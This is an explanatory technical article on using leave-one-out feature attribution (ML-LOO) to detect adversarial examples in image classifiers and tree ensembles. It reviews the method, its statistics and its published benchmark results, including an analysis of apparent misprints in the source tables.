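# Leave-one-out feature attribution as a test for adversarial examples: where it works and why it degrades on distant attacks

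## What is an adversarial example, and what does leaving out a feature reveal?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Leave-one-out attribution explains a model's prediction by replacing one feature of the input, such as a pixel or a measurement, with a fixed reference value, recording how much the prediction changes, and repeating this for every feature. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that these changes vary more from feature to feature in adversarial images than in ordinary ones, and proposed using this difference to flag suspicious inputs. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, tested a simplified version on models built from many decision trees, where it worked well in some settings and badly in others.

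NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial attacks back to 1988, and to work in 2004 on fooling linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues later coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a wrong label of their choosing. With hardly visible changes, they got AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

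Their experiment with handwritten digits shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to the damage it does. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) showed that, like neural networks, single decision trees and large ensembles of them are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

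Devos and colleagues define an adversarial example by three conditions. The altered input must lie close to the original, the model must classify the original correctly, and it must give the altered input a different label. The second condition separates adversarial examples from a model's ordinary mistakes. Closeness is an assumption about attackers, and real attackers do not always meet it. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing an optimal change.

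### How large is the change?

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three usual measures of perturbation size. Suppose an attacker changes three features by 0.1, 0 and −0.3.

- $L_0$ counts the altered features, here 2.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, here $\sqrt{0.01+0.09}\approx 0.32$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single feature, here 0.3.

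An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each feature at the same amount, no matter how many features the attacker changes. The tree experiments use this measure after rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that a change of 0.1 is comparable across features.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why a tiny change to each feature can be enough to fool a model. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves all $n$ features by $\epsilon$, each in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.5$, changing five features raises the total by 0.025, while changing all 784 pixels of a small digit image raises it by 3.92. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave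 linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

### How the models produce a probability

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

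A decision tree tests one feature at a time, with questions such as "is feature 4 below 0.3?". Each answer sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output value. A tree ensemble combines many such trees. Boosting adds trees one after another to reduce the remaining error, and the model turns the sum of their leaf values into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If three trees return 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, the sum is 1.6 and the probability is 0.83. The experiments use XGBoost, a boosted-tree system that every top-ten team in the 2015 KDD Cup used, according to *XGBoost* (2016). A random forest instead averages the probabilities from its trees, so 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.73.

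The third kind of ensemble, GROOT, is a forest designed to resist attack (Vos and Verwer, 2020, *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*). Ordinary training picks the test that best separates the classes, often measured by Gini impurity, which is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. GROOT instead computes the highest impurity an attacker could cause by moving nearby training points across the threshold, and picks the test for which this is lowest.

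All these tree models are step functions. Their output stays constant while a feature moves between two thresholds, then jumps when it crosses one.

### Just past the boundary, or well beyond it

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's preferred class changes. With two classes it lies where the probability $p$ of the positive class is 0.5. Confidence is the probability of whichever class the model predicts, and ambiguity puts the same information on a reversed scale:

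$$\text{ambiguity}(x) = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

It is 1 on the boundary, 0.2 at $p = 0.9$ (or at $p = 0.1$) and 0 when the model is certain.

An attacker who wants the smallest possible change stops as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the input just across the decision boundary, with confidence only slightly above one half. An attacker who can make a larger change may continue until the model is confidently wrong. Both aims date back to 2013. NIST notes that Szegedy and colleagues minimised the change, whereas Biggio and colleagues sought maximum confidence. A simple attack can make a model confidently wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel of digit images by up to 0.25 in a single step, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

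Devos, Meert and Davis produced both kinds of attack on the same models. Their closest attacks use the smallest change that flips the prediction. Their distant attacks may use two or five times the median size of those changes. On phoneme, a dataset with only five features, mean ambiguity was 0.017 for normal inputs, 0.68 for the closest attacks and 0.008 for attacks at five times the median. These values correspond to confidence of about 99.2%, 66% and 99.6%, so the models' confidence was, on average, slightly higher on the distant attacks than on normal inputs.

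### Leaving out one feature

Let $f(x)_c$ be the probability that a model gives to class $c$, and let $x_{(i)}$ be the input $x$ with feature $i$ set to the reference value, often 0. Yang and colleagues define the leave-one-out attribution of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i(x) = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

where $c$ is the class the model predicts for the intact input. A positive value means that the feature supports the prediction, and a negative value that it counts against it.

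Take a small invented model with three features, which computes $z = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_3 - 1$ and returns $\sigma(z)$ as the probability of the positive class. For the input (0.8, 0.5, 0.4), $z$ is 1.6 and the probability is 0.832, so the model predicts the positive class. Setting each feature to 0 in turn gives:

| Feature set to 0 | $z$ | Probability | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −0.8 | 0.310 | 0.522 |
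| $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.186 |
| $x_3$ | 2.4 | 0.917 | −0.085 |

The prediction depends mainly on $x_1$, and leaving it out flips the label. The third feature lowered the probability. The calculation needs one run of the model on the intact input and one more per feature, or 785 runs for a 784-pixel image. It needs no access to the model's internals. The choice of reference value matters because a feature that already equals it gets an attribution of exactly 0, regardless of its role in the model.

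The idea began as a way to inspect image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". Covering a whole region at a time is coarser than removing single pixels.

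In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to language. They erased words, or set single dimensions of a word's numerical representation to 0, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that erasing them made the correct label more likely. One was "revelatory" in a negative film review that read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams".

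Both earlier methods track the correct label, which nobody knows when a deployed model receives a new input. Yang and colleagues' formula tracks the predicted label instead. An adversarial example's predicted label is wrong, so the attributions show which features support the mistake.

Gradient methods use only the slope of the class score at the input, which amounts to replacing the model with a straight-line approximation, as *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains. Leave-one-out attribution moves the feature all the way to its reference value, so the resulting change in score includes the effect of any curvature in between. It also works on trees, where the slope is zero almost everywhere.

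Shapley values, which the KernelSHAP method estimates, average a feature's effect over the possible combinations of the other features. They differ from leave-one-out scores when features duplicate each other. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever either of two features is present. If both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out attribution gives each feature a score of 0, while Shapley values give each 0.5.

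### How to judge a detector

A detector assigns every input a score, with higher scores meant to indicate adversarial examples. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores above a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two adversarial examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The adversarial example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

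A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank normal inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones. Ambiguity falls below 0.5 on the phoneme dataset, where the distant attacks leave the model more confident than normal inputs do. Reversing the score would fix the ranking for those attacks but ruin it for the closest ones, and a defender does not know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

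AUC also averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that no operator would accept. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the share of attacks a detector catches when its threshold lets it wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of normal inputs. Even the 1% setting would raise 10,000 false alarms per million normal inputs. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few attacks at a low false-alarm rate. Against one attack on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a rival detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.945, but its catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate was 0.00 to two decimals.

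## How are the attributions turned into a detector?

The detector began with a difference that Yang and colleagues observed between the attributions for original and altered images. They computed leave-one-out attributions on a residual network (ResNet), a common type of image classifier, for images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then altered the images with Carlini and Wagner's attack and repeated the calculation. The alterations were too small to see, but the attributions were so much more widely spread that the difference was obvious when plotted. Yang and colleagues call this wider spread "feature disagreement".

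A deployed model receives either an image or its altered copy, so a detector can't rely on comparing the two. Yang and colleagues also compared altered images with unrelated natural ones. Most altered images had a wider spread of attributions than an arbitrary natural image, so a detector can use one cut-off for all inputs.

They conjecture that attacks tend to push inputs into an unstable region of the decision surface. The model's probability for a class can be thought of as the height of a landscape, with one horizontal direction per feature. On a plateau, changing a single feature hardly alters the height, so all the attributions are close to zero. On a steep slope, changing some features raises the height and changing others lowers it, by different amounts. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary tends to leave the input on such a slope.

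Earlier research gave this idea some support. Ghorbani and colleagues found that small changes to an image can greatly alter gradient-based explanations, and Yeh and colleagues found that these explanations are less sensitive on networks trained to resist attack. Yang and colleagues inferred that the sensitivity might come from the model rather than the explanation method. If so, attributions could reveal how stable the model is around an input.

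Leave-one-out attribution is a rather coarse test of that stability. Changing a single pixel value from 0.8 to 0 moves an image by an $L_2$ distance of 0.8. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the same work, reports that Carlini and Wagner's attack moved images by only 0.31 on average. The attack affects the model's output more with a smaller change because it chooses the direction of that change.

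### Measuring the spread

Yang and colleagues tried three measures of spread on the list of attributions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

- The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
- The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median.
- The interquartile range (IQR) is the 75th percentile minus the 25th, or the width of the middle half of the list.

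All three ignore the average level of the attributions, because adding the same amount to every $\phi_i$ leaves the spread unchanged. The model's probability for the intact input appears in every attribution, so it doesn't affect the spread, which depends only on the $d$ probabilities that the model returns after each removal. If every removal lowered the probability by 0.4, the score would be 0, although the prediction would depend heavily on every feature.

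This example uses eight invented attributions for a normal input, which the model classifies with 97% confidence, and eight for an attacked input, which it classifies with 60% confidence.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Attacked | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.22 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

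For the attacked input, the mean is 0.06 and the average squared distance from it is 0.0216, so the standard deviation is 0.147. The sorted values are −0.14, −0.10, −0.06, 0.03, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30. Their median is 0.055, and the median distance from the median is 0.135. Yang and colleagues define a percentile as the smallest value that has at least the required share of the list at or below it. (Their printed formula counts only values strictly below, in which case no smallest value exists, but the intention is clear.) With eight values, the 25th percentile is the second smallest, −0.10, and the 75th is the sixth smallest, 0.15, so the IQR is 0.25.

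The table below gives the same calculations for the normal input. Its last row raises only the attribution of feature 6, from 0.04 to 0.60, as might happen if the prediction depended on a single feature.

| Input | Standard deviation | Median absolute deviation | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Attacked | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.25 |
| Normal, with one decisive feature | 0.197 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

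A detector that flags any input whose IQR exceeds 0.10 would flag the attacked input and pass both normal ones. No threshold on the standard deviation could do the same, because the normal input with one decisive feature has a larger standard deviation than the attacked input.

An operator can set the threshold using normal inputs alone. If 50 out of 1,000 normal inputs have an IQR above 0.10, a threshold of 0.10 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But without examples of attacks, the operator can't tell how many attacks the detector will catch.

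Yang and colleagues chose the IQR because a few extreme values barely affect it, and because it performed slightly better than the other two measures. On CIFAR-10, all three measures did well, though the IQR had the highest AUC against each of three attacks. We would expect similar results if the attributions roughly followed a bell curve, because the IQR would then be about 1.35 times the standard deviation and both would rank inputs in almost the same order. The choice of measure matters more when a few features have much larger attributions than the rest.

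The IQR's robustness is a drawback in such cases. If more than three quarters of the attributions are exactly 0, the IQR is also 0, regardless of the other values. An attack that makes the prediction depend on a handful of features out of hundreds could raise the standard deviation without changing the IQR.

The detector can also use other attribution methods instead of leave-one-out. Yang and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. The IQR of these attributions also separated attacked from natural images, but less well than leave-one-out.

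### Looking inside the network

A threshold on the final output works for attacks that stop near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack can also go further, and its formula shows how. Let $F(x')_j$ be the logit of class $j$ for the altered image $x'$, and $y$ the correct class. The attack looks for the $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2 + \alpha \max\Big\{F(x')_y - \max_{j\neq y}F(x')_j + c,\; 0\Big\}$$

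The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, that disappears only when some wrong class leads the correct one by at least $c$. With $c = 0$, the attack can stop at the boundary, but with $c = 5$ and only two classes, it must continue until the model is at least 99.3% confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues used values of $c$ up to 50.

They found that several existing detectors did badly when confidence varied from one adversarial example to the next, and they acknowledge that the IQR of the output attributions "suffers from the same problem". A high-confidence attack has moved past the region near the decision boundary, where the model's output changes quickly, into a region where the output is nearly flat.

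To solve this, Yang and colleagues also measured the spread at neurons in the middle layers. A high-confidence adversarial example is almost identical to the original image, yet the network confidently assigns it to a different class. The network's representation of it must therefore move away from that of the original between the input and the output, and they say this happens gradually, layer by layer. They expect the middle layers to contain signs of uncertainty that have disappeared by the output.

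This argument is plausible but incomplete. A representation partway between two classes does not necessarily produce widely spread attributions, and a network could in principle make most of the switch between classes in one layer. The case for using the middle layers therefore depends on how well the finished detector performs.

The attributions themselves need only a small change of formula. If $f_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, meaning the number it outputs for input $x$, then the attribution of feature $i$ to that neuron is

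$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is again the input with feature $i$ set to the reference value. Each neuron now has its own list of $d$ attributions and its own IQR. These IQRs are not directly comparable, because one neuron's activations may vary between 0 and 1 and another's between 0 and 50. Simply averaging them would let the neurons with the largest activations dominate.

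ML-LOO combines them with logistic regression, which multiplies each neuron's spread by a learned weight, adds a constant and passes the total through the sigmoid function:

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_n w_n\,\mathrm{IQR}(\phi_{f_n}(x))\Big)$$

Suppose a detector uses the final output and two middle neurons, A and B, with weights of 20, 5 and 0.3 and a constant of −3.

| Input | Output IQR | Neuron A IQR | Neuron B IQR | Weighted total | Probability of attack |
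|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 0.10 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| High-confidence attack | 0.01 | 0.40 | 6 | 1 | 0.73 |

A detector that looked only at the output would rank the normal input as more suspicious. The two middle neurons reverse that ranking.

The learned weights can also be negative, so if attacks make some neuron's attributions less spread out than usual, the regression can count a narrow spread there as a sign of attack. A plain threshold cannot do this because it always counts a wider spread as more suspicious.

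ML-LOO needs examples of attacks to learn the weights. For each attack method, Yang and colleagues altered 2,000 images that the network had classified correctly. They trained the detector on 1,000 of the adversarial images and their originals, and kept the rest for testing. Because the network had classified all the normal training images correctly, the regression could not learn how an adversarial example differs from an ordinary mistake, which may also lie close to the boundary.

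Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), who present a rival detector in *PASA*, object to this dependence on known attacks. They call a detector supervised if its training requires both normal and adversarial examples, and unsupervised if it requires only normal ones. Supervised detection relies on the defender knowing in advance what the attacks will look like. They add that training a separate detector for each attack takes a lot of resources and may be impractical when there are many attacks.

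### Counting the model runs

An image has $d = h \times w \times c$ features, where $h$ and $w$ are its height and width in pixels and $c$ is now the number of colour channels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 features, since each pixel has red, green and blue values. Checking the photograph takes $d + 1$ = 3,073 runs of the network, about four times as many as a small greyscale image of a digit needs.

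Adding the middle layers requires no extra runs, because each run already computes the activations of all neurons and the detector only has to record them. However, the defender then needs access to the inside of the network, not just the output probabilities used for the output score.

Training repeats the whole procedure for every example, so 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them adversarial, require about 6.1 million runs of the network. A new attack method adds 1,000 adversarial images and 3.1 million runs, even if the defender reuses the natural images. The heavy computation that Bhusal and colleagues criticise therefore comes from the number of features and attacks, and hardly at all from the use of hidden layers.

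Yang and colleagues name "query inefficiency" as a limitation and suggest computing attributions for a random sample of pixels, as they did in one experiment to estimate the standard deviation. Sampling 200 pixels would take 201 runs instead of 3,073, and if the attributions followed a bell curve, it would typically give the standard deviation to within about 5%. The estimate would be less reliable if a few pixels accounted for most of the spread, since a small sample could easily miss them.

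### The version for trees

Most detectors for neural networks can't be used on tree ensembles, as Devos and colleagues point out, because they rely on gradients, intermediate layers or changes to the network. The output score needs none of these. For a tree ensemble $T$ that gives an input $x$ the probability $p_T(x)$, they compute

$$\text{score}(x) = \mathrm{std}_k\big\{p_T(x) - p_T(x_{(k)})\big\}$$

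where $x_{(k)}$ is the input with feature $k$ set to 0 and $\mathrm{std}_k$ is the standard deviation over all features. Devos, Perini and colleagues, in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, later used the same formula. Both papers call it ML-LOO, but it has no layers and no logistic regression. It is a leave-one-out score: the spread of the attributions of a single output.

Yang and colleagues had tested almost the same thing on a neural network. Their experiment with attackers who know how the detector works included a version that thresholds only the standard deviation for the predicted class, which they described as a simpler, single-layer variant. Bhusal and colleagues also make the distinction in practice. They describe ML-LOO as a set of detectors trained on particular attacks, but list "LOO", citing the same paper, among the unsupervised detectors they compare with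 their own.

| | ML-LOO (Yang and colleagues) | Leave-one-out score (Devos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | IQR at each neuron, combined by logistic regression | Standard deviation |
| Outputs used | Many neurons in selected layers | One probability |
| Training data | 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 natural images per attack | None |
| Reference value | A fixed value such as 0 | 0, the feature's minimum after rescaling |

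The trees' poor results on distant attacks are therefore not evidence that ML-LOO would fail in the same way. Yang and colleagues added the middle layers because they expected the output score to miss high-confidence attacks. A tree ensemble has no middle layers, and the formula above uses only the trees' combined prediction. But each tree also has its own output, so one could measure the spread at each tree and train a regression on those values.

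Yang and colleagues track the probability of the predicted class, while the tree formula can use the probability of the positive class throughout. This difference doesn't affect the standard deviation in the tree experiments, because they all have two classes, whose probabilities add up to 1. Switching classes therefore turns every attribution $\phi_k$ into $-\phi_k$, which leaves their standard deviation unchanged. In the three-feature model from the previous section, the attributions for the positive class were 0.522, 0.186 and −0.085. Their standard deviation is 0.248, as is that of −0.522, −0.186 and 0.085. With three or more classes, switching classes no longer just flips the signs, because the probability lost by one class can go to any of the others.

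Devos and colleagues do not explain why they use the standard deviation instead of the IQR, but it suits their data. Phoneme, the dataset with the fewest features, has five, so the IQR would be the difference between the second- and fourth-largest attributions and would ignore the largest and smallest. In datasets with more features, many attributions may be exactly 0. For example, if an ensemble's only test on a feature is whether it is below 0.3, changing that feature from 0.25 to 0 does not change the ensemble's output.

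### What it means to set a feature to zero

Both versions use 0 as the reference value, but its meaning differs. In an image, 0 is black. In the tree experiments, Devos and colleagues rescale each feature with the formula $(v - \text{min})/(\text{max} - \text{min})$, where $v$ is the original value, so 0 is the lowest value of that feature in the data. For example, one of their datasets describes housing in California and includes latitude. Setting latitude to 0 moves a home to the southern end of the state rather than removing the information about its location. This is a big change for a home in the far north but a small one for a home already near the southern end. The attribution therefore reflects how far a feature is from its minimum as well as how much the model relies on it.

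Black backgrounds are a further complication. In an image of a white digit on black, most pixels may be 0, so their attributions are exactly 0. An attack that adds faint noise to the background raises those pixels slightly above 0, so they can have non-zero attributions. If more than three quarters of the original's pixels were black, the IQR of its attributions was exactly 0, and the noise can raise it even if the model is no less stable around the altered image. A detector could therefore succeed on such images partly because the background is no longer perfectly black.

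## How well does it catch attacks on image classifiers?

ML-LOO did best on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 1.000 against all six attacks they tried. MNIST images typically have black backgrounds. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rarely do, so results on them give a better idea of what the detector can do.

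### Attacks included in the training data

In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on the same kind of attack they had trained it on. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the image. For each CIFAR dataset, they trained a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly.

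The six attacks work in different ways:

- FGSM, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the model's error.
- PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind, and after each one pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond a fixed limit.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for a small $L_2$ change that flips the label.
- DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat, steps towards it, and repeats this with a new approximation until the label flips.
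- The Boundary attack also looks for a small $L_2$ change, but needs only the model's decisions and not its gradients.
- JSMA tries to change as few features as possible, choosing influential ones as it goes.

Each cell below gives ML-LOO's AUC, followed by the share of attacks it caught with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Attack | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet |
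|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.000 / 0.98 | 0.995 / 0.86 | 0.977 / 0.33 | 0.967 / 0.33 |
| PGD | 1.000 / 0.99 | 0.999 / 0.96 | 0.997 / 0.99 | 0.999 / 0.94 |
| FGSM | 1.000 / 0.99 | 0.997 / 0.82 | 1.000 / 0.99 | 1.000 / 0.99 |
| JSMA | 1.000 / 0.99 | 0.981 / 0.46 | 0.964 / 0.12 | 0.964 / 0.42 |
| DeepFool | 1.000 / 1.00 | 0.994 / 0.89 | 0.976 / 0.24 | 0.970 / 0.41 |
| Boundary | 1.000 / 1.00 | 0.997 / 0.92 | 0.980 / 0.31 | 0.972 / 0.49 |

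The AUCs are all above 0.96, but the catch rates range from 12% to 100%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 86% of the attacks on the ResNet and only 33% of those on the DenseNet, even though the AUCs were close, at 0.995 and 0.977.

The AUC helps to explain this, because 1 minus the AUC is the average share of natural images that score higher than an adversarial one. That share is 0.5% on the ResNet and 2.3% on the DenseNet. At the 1% false-alarm setting, an adversarial image must outscore 99% of natural images to be flagged, and the DenseNet average is just short of that, at 97.7%. Accepting 5% false alarms on the DenseNet would catch 84% of the attacks, and accepting 10% would catch 98%.

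The 1% figures are also less certain than the AUCs. With 1,000 natural test images, the threshold depends on the ten or so that score highest, so a few unusual photographs could move it. This matters most on the DenseNet, where the catch rate rises steeply as the threshold falls.

On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and the CIFAR-100 ResNet, ML-LOO caught at least 94% of the FGSM and PGD attacks at the 1% setting, but at most 49% of any other kind. FGSM and PGD can use the full change allowed to each pixel, whereas the other four attacks try to keep the total change small. So on these two networks, the multi-layer detector did better against attacks that make larger changes. One would expect the opposite from the simple leave-one-out score, which relies on the model being unsure of its answer.

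### Comparison with three rivals

Yang and colleagues compared ML-LOO with three detectors that also use the network's hidden layers. KD+BU combines the density of training images around an input with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. LID estimates the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring points spread out. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations are from those typical of each class.

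ML-LOO had the highest or joint-highest AUC in 21 of the 24 combinations in the table. Its lead was largest on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where LID's AUC was only 0.71 to 0.74 against the four attacks that look for small changes. LID did slightly better than ML-LOO against JSMA on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and both LID and the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better against the Boundary attack on the DenseNet.

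At a 1% false-alarm rate, ML-LOO did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. It caught 33% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks, 12% of JSMA, 24% of DeepFool and 31% of Boundary, compared with 48%, 41%, 51% and 62% for the Mahalanobis detector. Yang and colleagues' statement that ML-LOO was superior for all attacks that minimise $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance is therefore too strong. It holds for most of their AUCs, but not for the catch rates on this network.

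### The figures that appear twice

The table above leaves out the CIFAR-100 DenseNet because half of its published results are almost certainly misprints. In the 2019 preprint by Yang and colleagues, the figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack, PGD and FGSM are identical to those for JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary, in that order. All 48 numbers match (the AUC and three catch rates for each of four detectors and three attacks), which can't be a coincidence. The conference version repeats both sets unchanged.

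The repeated DenseNet figures probably belong to JSMA, DeepFool and Boundary. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, LID had an AUC of 0.984 against PGD and 0.714 against DeepFool. The DenseNet figure printed for both attacks is 0.732, which is much closer to the DeepFool result. Similarly, LID's AUCs on the ResNet were 0.985 against FGSM and 0.732 against Boundary, and the DenseNet figure printed for both is 0.751. ML-LOO's results also fit this explanation. At the 1% setting, it caught at least 82% of PGD and FGSM attacks on every other network, but the repeated figures are 21% for PGD and 31% for FGSM.

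The Carlini–Wagner attack and JSMA gave similar results on the ResNet, so this comparison can't distinguish between them. But if someone copied the three columns as a block, the remaining column belongs to JSMA.

The other 24 results show no such problem. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it seems reasonable to treat the results for three attacks as missing and provisionally accept the AUCs of 0.958 for JSMA, 0.971 for DeepFool and 0.974 for Boundary. On this reading, ML-LOO caught only 7% of JSMA, 21% of DeepFool and 31% of Boundary attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, which makes this its weakest network overall, although the average AUC barely shows it.

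### Attacks missing from the training data

Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on the Carlini–Wagner attack alone, then tested it on the other five to see how well it detects unfamiliar attacks. They say the experiment covered all three image collections, but their table gives results only for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Each cell below again shows the AUC and the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

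| Attack tested | Trained on the same attack | Trained on Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0.997 / 0.92 | 0.994 / 0.82 |
| DeepFool | 0.994 / 0.89 | 0.992 / 0.72 |
| JSMA | 0.981 / 0.46 | 0.984 / 0.45 |
| PGD | 0.999 / 0.96 | 0.879 / 0.21 |
| FGSM | 0.997 / 0.82 | 0.796 / 0.04 |

The detector transferred well to Boundary, DeepFool and JSMA, which, like the attack it was trained on, search for a small change. It transferred badly to FGSM, where it caught 4% of attacks instead of 82%. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack can detect unknown attacks, even those that minimise $L_\infty$ or don't use gradients. The AUC of 0.796 on FGSM shows some ability to detect it, but the detector would be of little practical use against FGSM if it missed 96% of attacks at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

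The drop for PGD is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the two columns seem to come from different test images. KD+BU's results offer a check, since they don't depend on which attack the detectors train on. Its transfer test results match the main experiment exactly for FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA and Boundary, but for PGD its AUC is 0.753 instead of 0.834. The lower AUC and all three catch rates match those in a separate experiment with PGD attacks of varying strength.

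If the transfer test used those images, its result should be compared with the AUC of 0.953 that ML-LOO achieved on them after training on the same mixture. Training on the wrong attack would then have lowered the AUC by about 0.07 rather than 0.12. KD+BU's results for FGSM are the same in both experiments, so its much larger drop there can't be explained this way.

The other detectors also had difficulty with PGD and FGSM. LID's AUC was 0.763 for PGD and 0.610 for FGSM, and the Mahalanobis detector's was 0.818 for PGD and 0.730 for FGSM. ML-LOO had the highest AUC for both attacks. At the 1% setting, however, it had a clear advantage only against DeepFool and Boundary, and it caught slightly fewer FGSM attacks than LID or the Mahalanobis detector.

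### An independent test on CIFAR-10

In *Segmentation Fault*, Al Bared and Nassar (2021) rebuilt ML-LOO and tested it on a different CIFAR-10 classifier, a 26-layer convolutional network that labelled 89% of test images correctly. They compared three versions. The first measured the IQR for the predicted class only, the second for all ten outputs, and the third for 3,810 neurons from the last 20 layers. They fed each version's IQRs to a trained classifier. The table gives the AUCs with XGBoost, alongside the original ResNet results.

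| Version | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 0.728 | 0.748 | 0.793 | 0.918 |
| Ten outputs | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.829 | 0.967 |
| Many layers | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.763 | 0.984 |
| Original ML-LOO | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

The Carlini–Wagner result held up well. Even the single-output version had an AUC of 0.918, which supports the original observation that this attack widens the spread of attributions. The other three results are far below the originals. Al Bared and Nassar themselves were "a bit more cautious" about treating the wider spread as an effect of all attacks.

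Differences in method could explain part of the gap. Al Bared and Nassar took the absolute value of each attribution before computing the IQR, which removes the distinction between features that support a prediction and features that oppose it. If half of an input's attributions are −0.2 and half are 0.2, their IQR is 0.4, but after this step it is 0. They also mixed three perturbation sizes for FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, so one detector had to handle every size.

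Failed attacks may also have lowered the AUC against FGSM. In one batch of 128 images, the classifier still labelled 41% correctly after the smallest FGSM attack, and 13% and 12% after the two larger ones, so these images were not adversarial examples. If they stayed in the test set and scored like normal images, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.89 against FGSM, which is close to the measured 0.871. But the same calculation would limit the AUC for the Carlini–Wagner attack to about 0.91, and the measured value was 0.984, so failed attacks are not a complete explanation.

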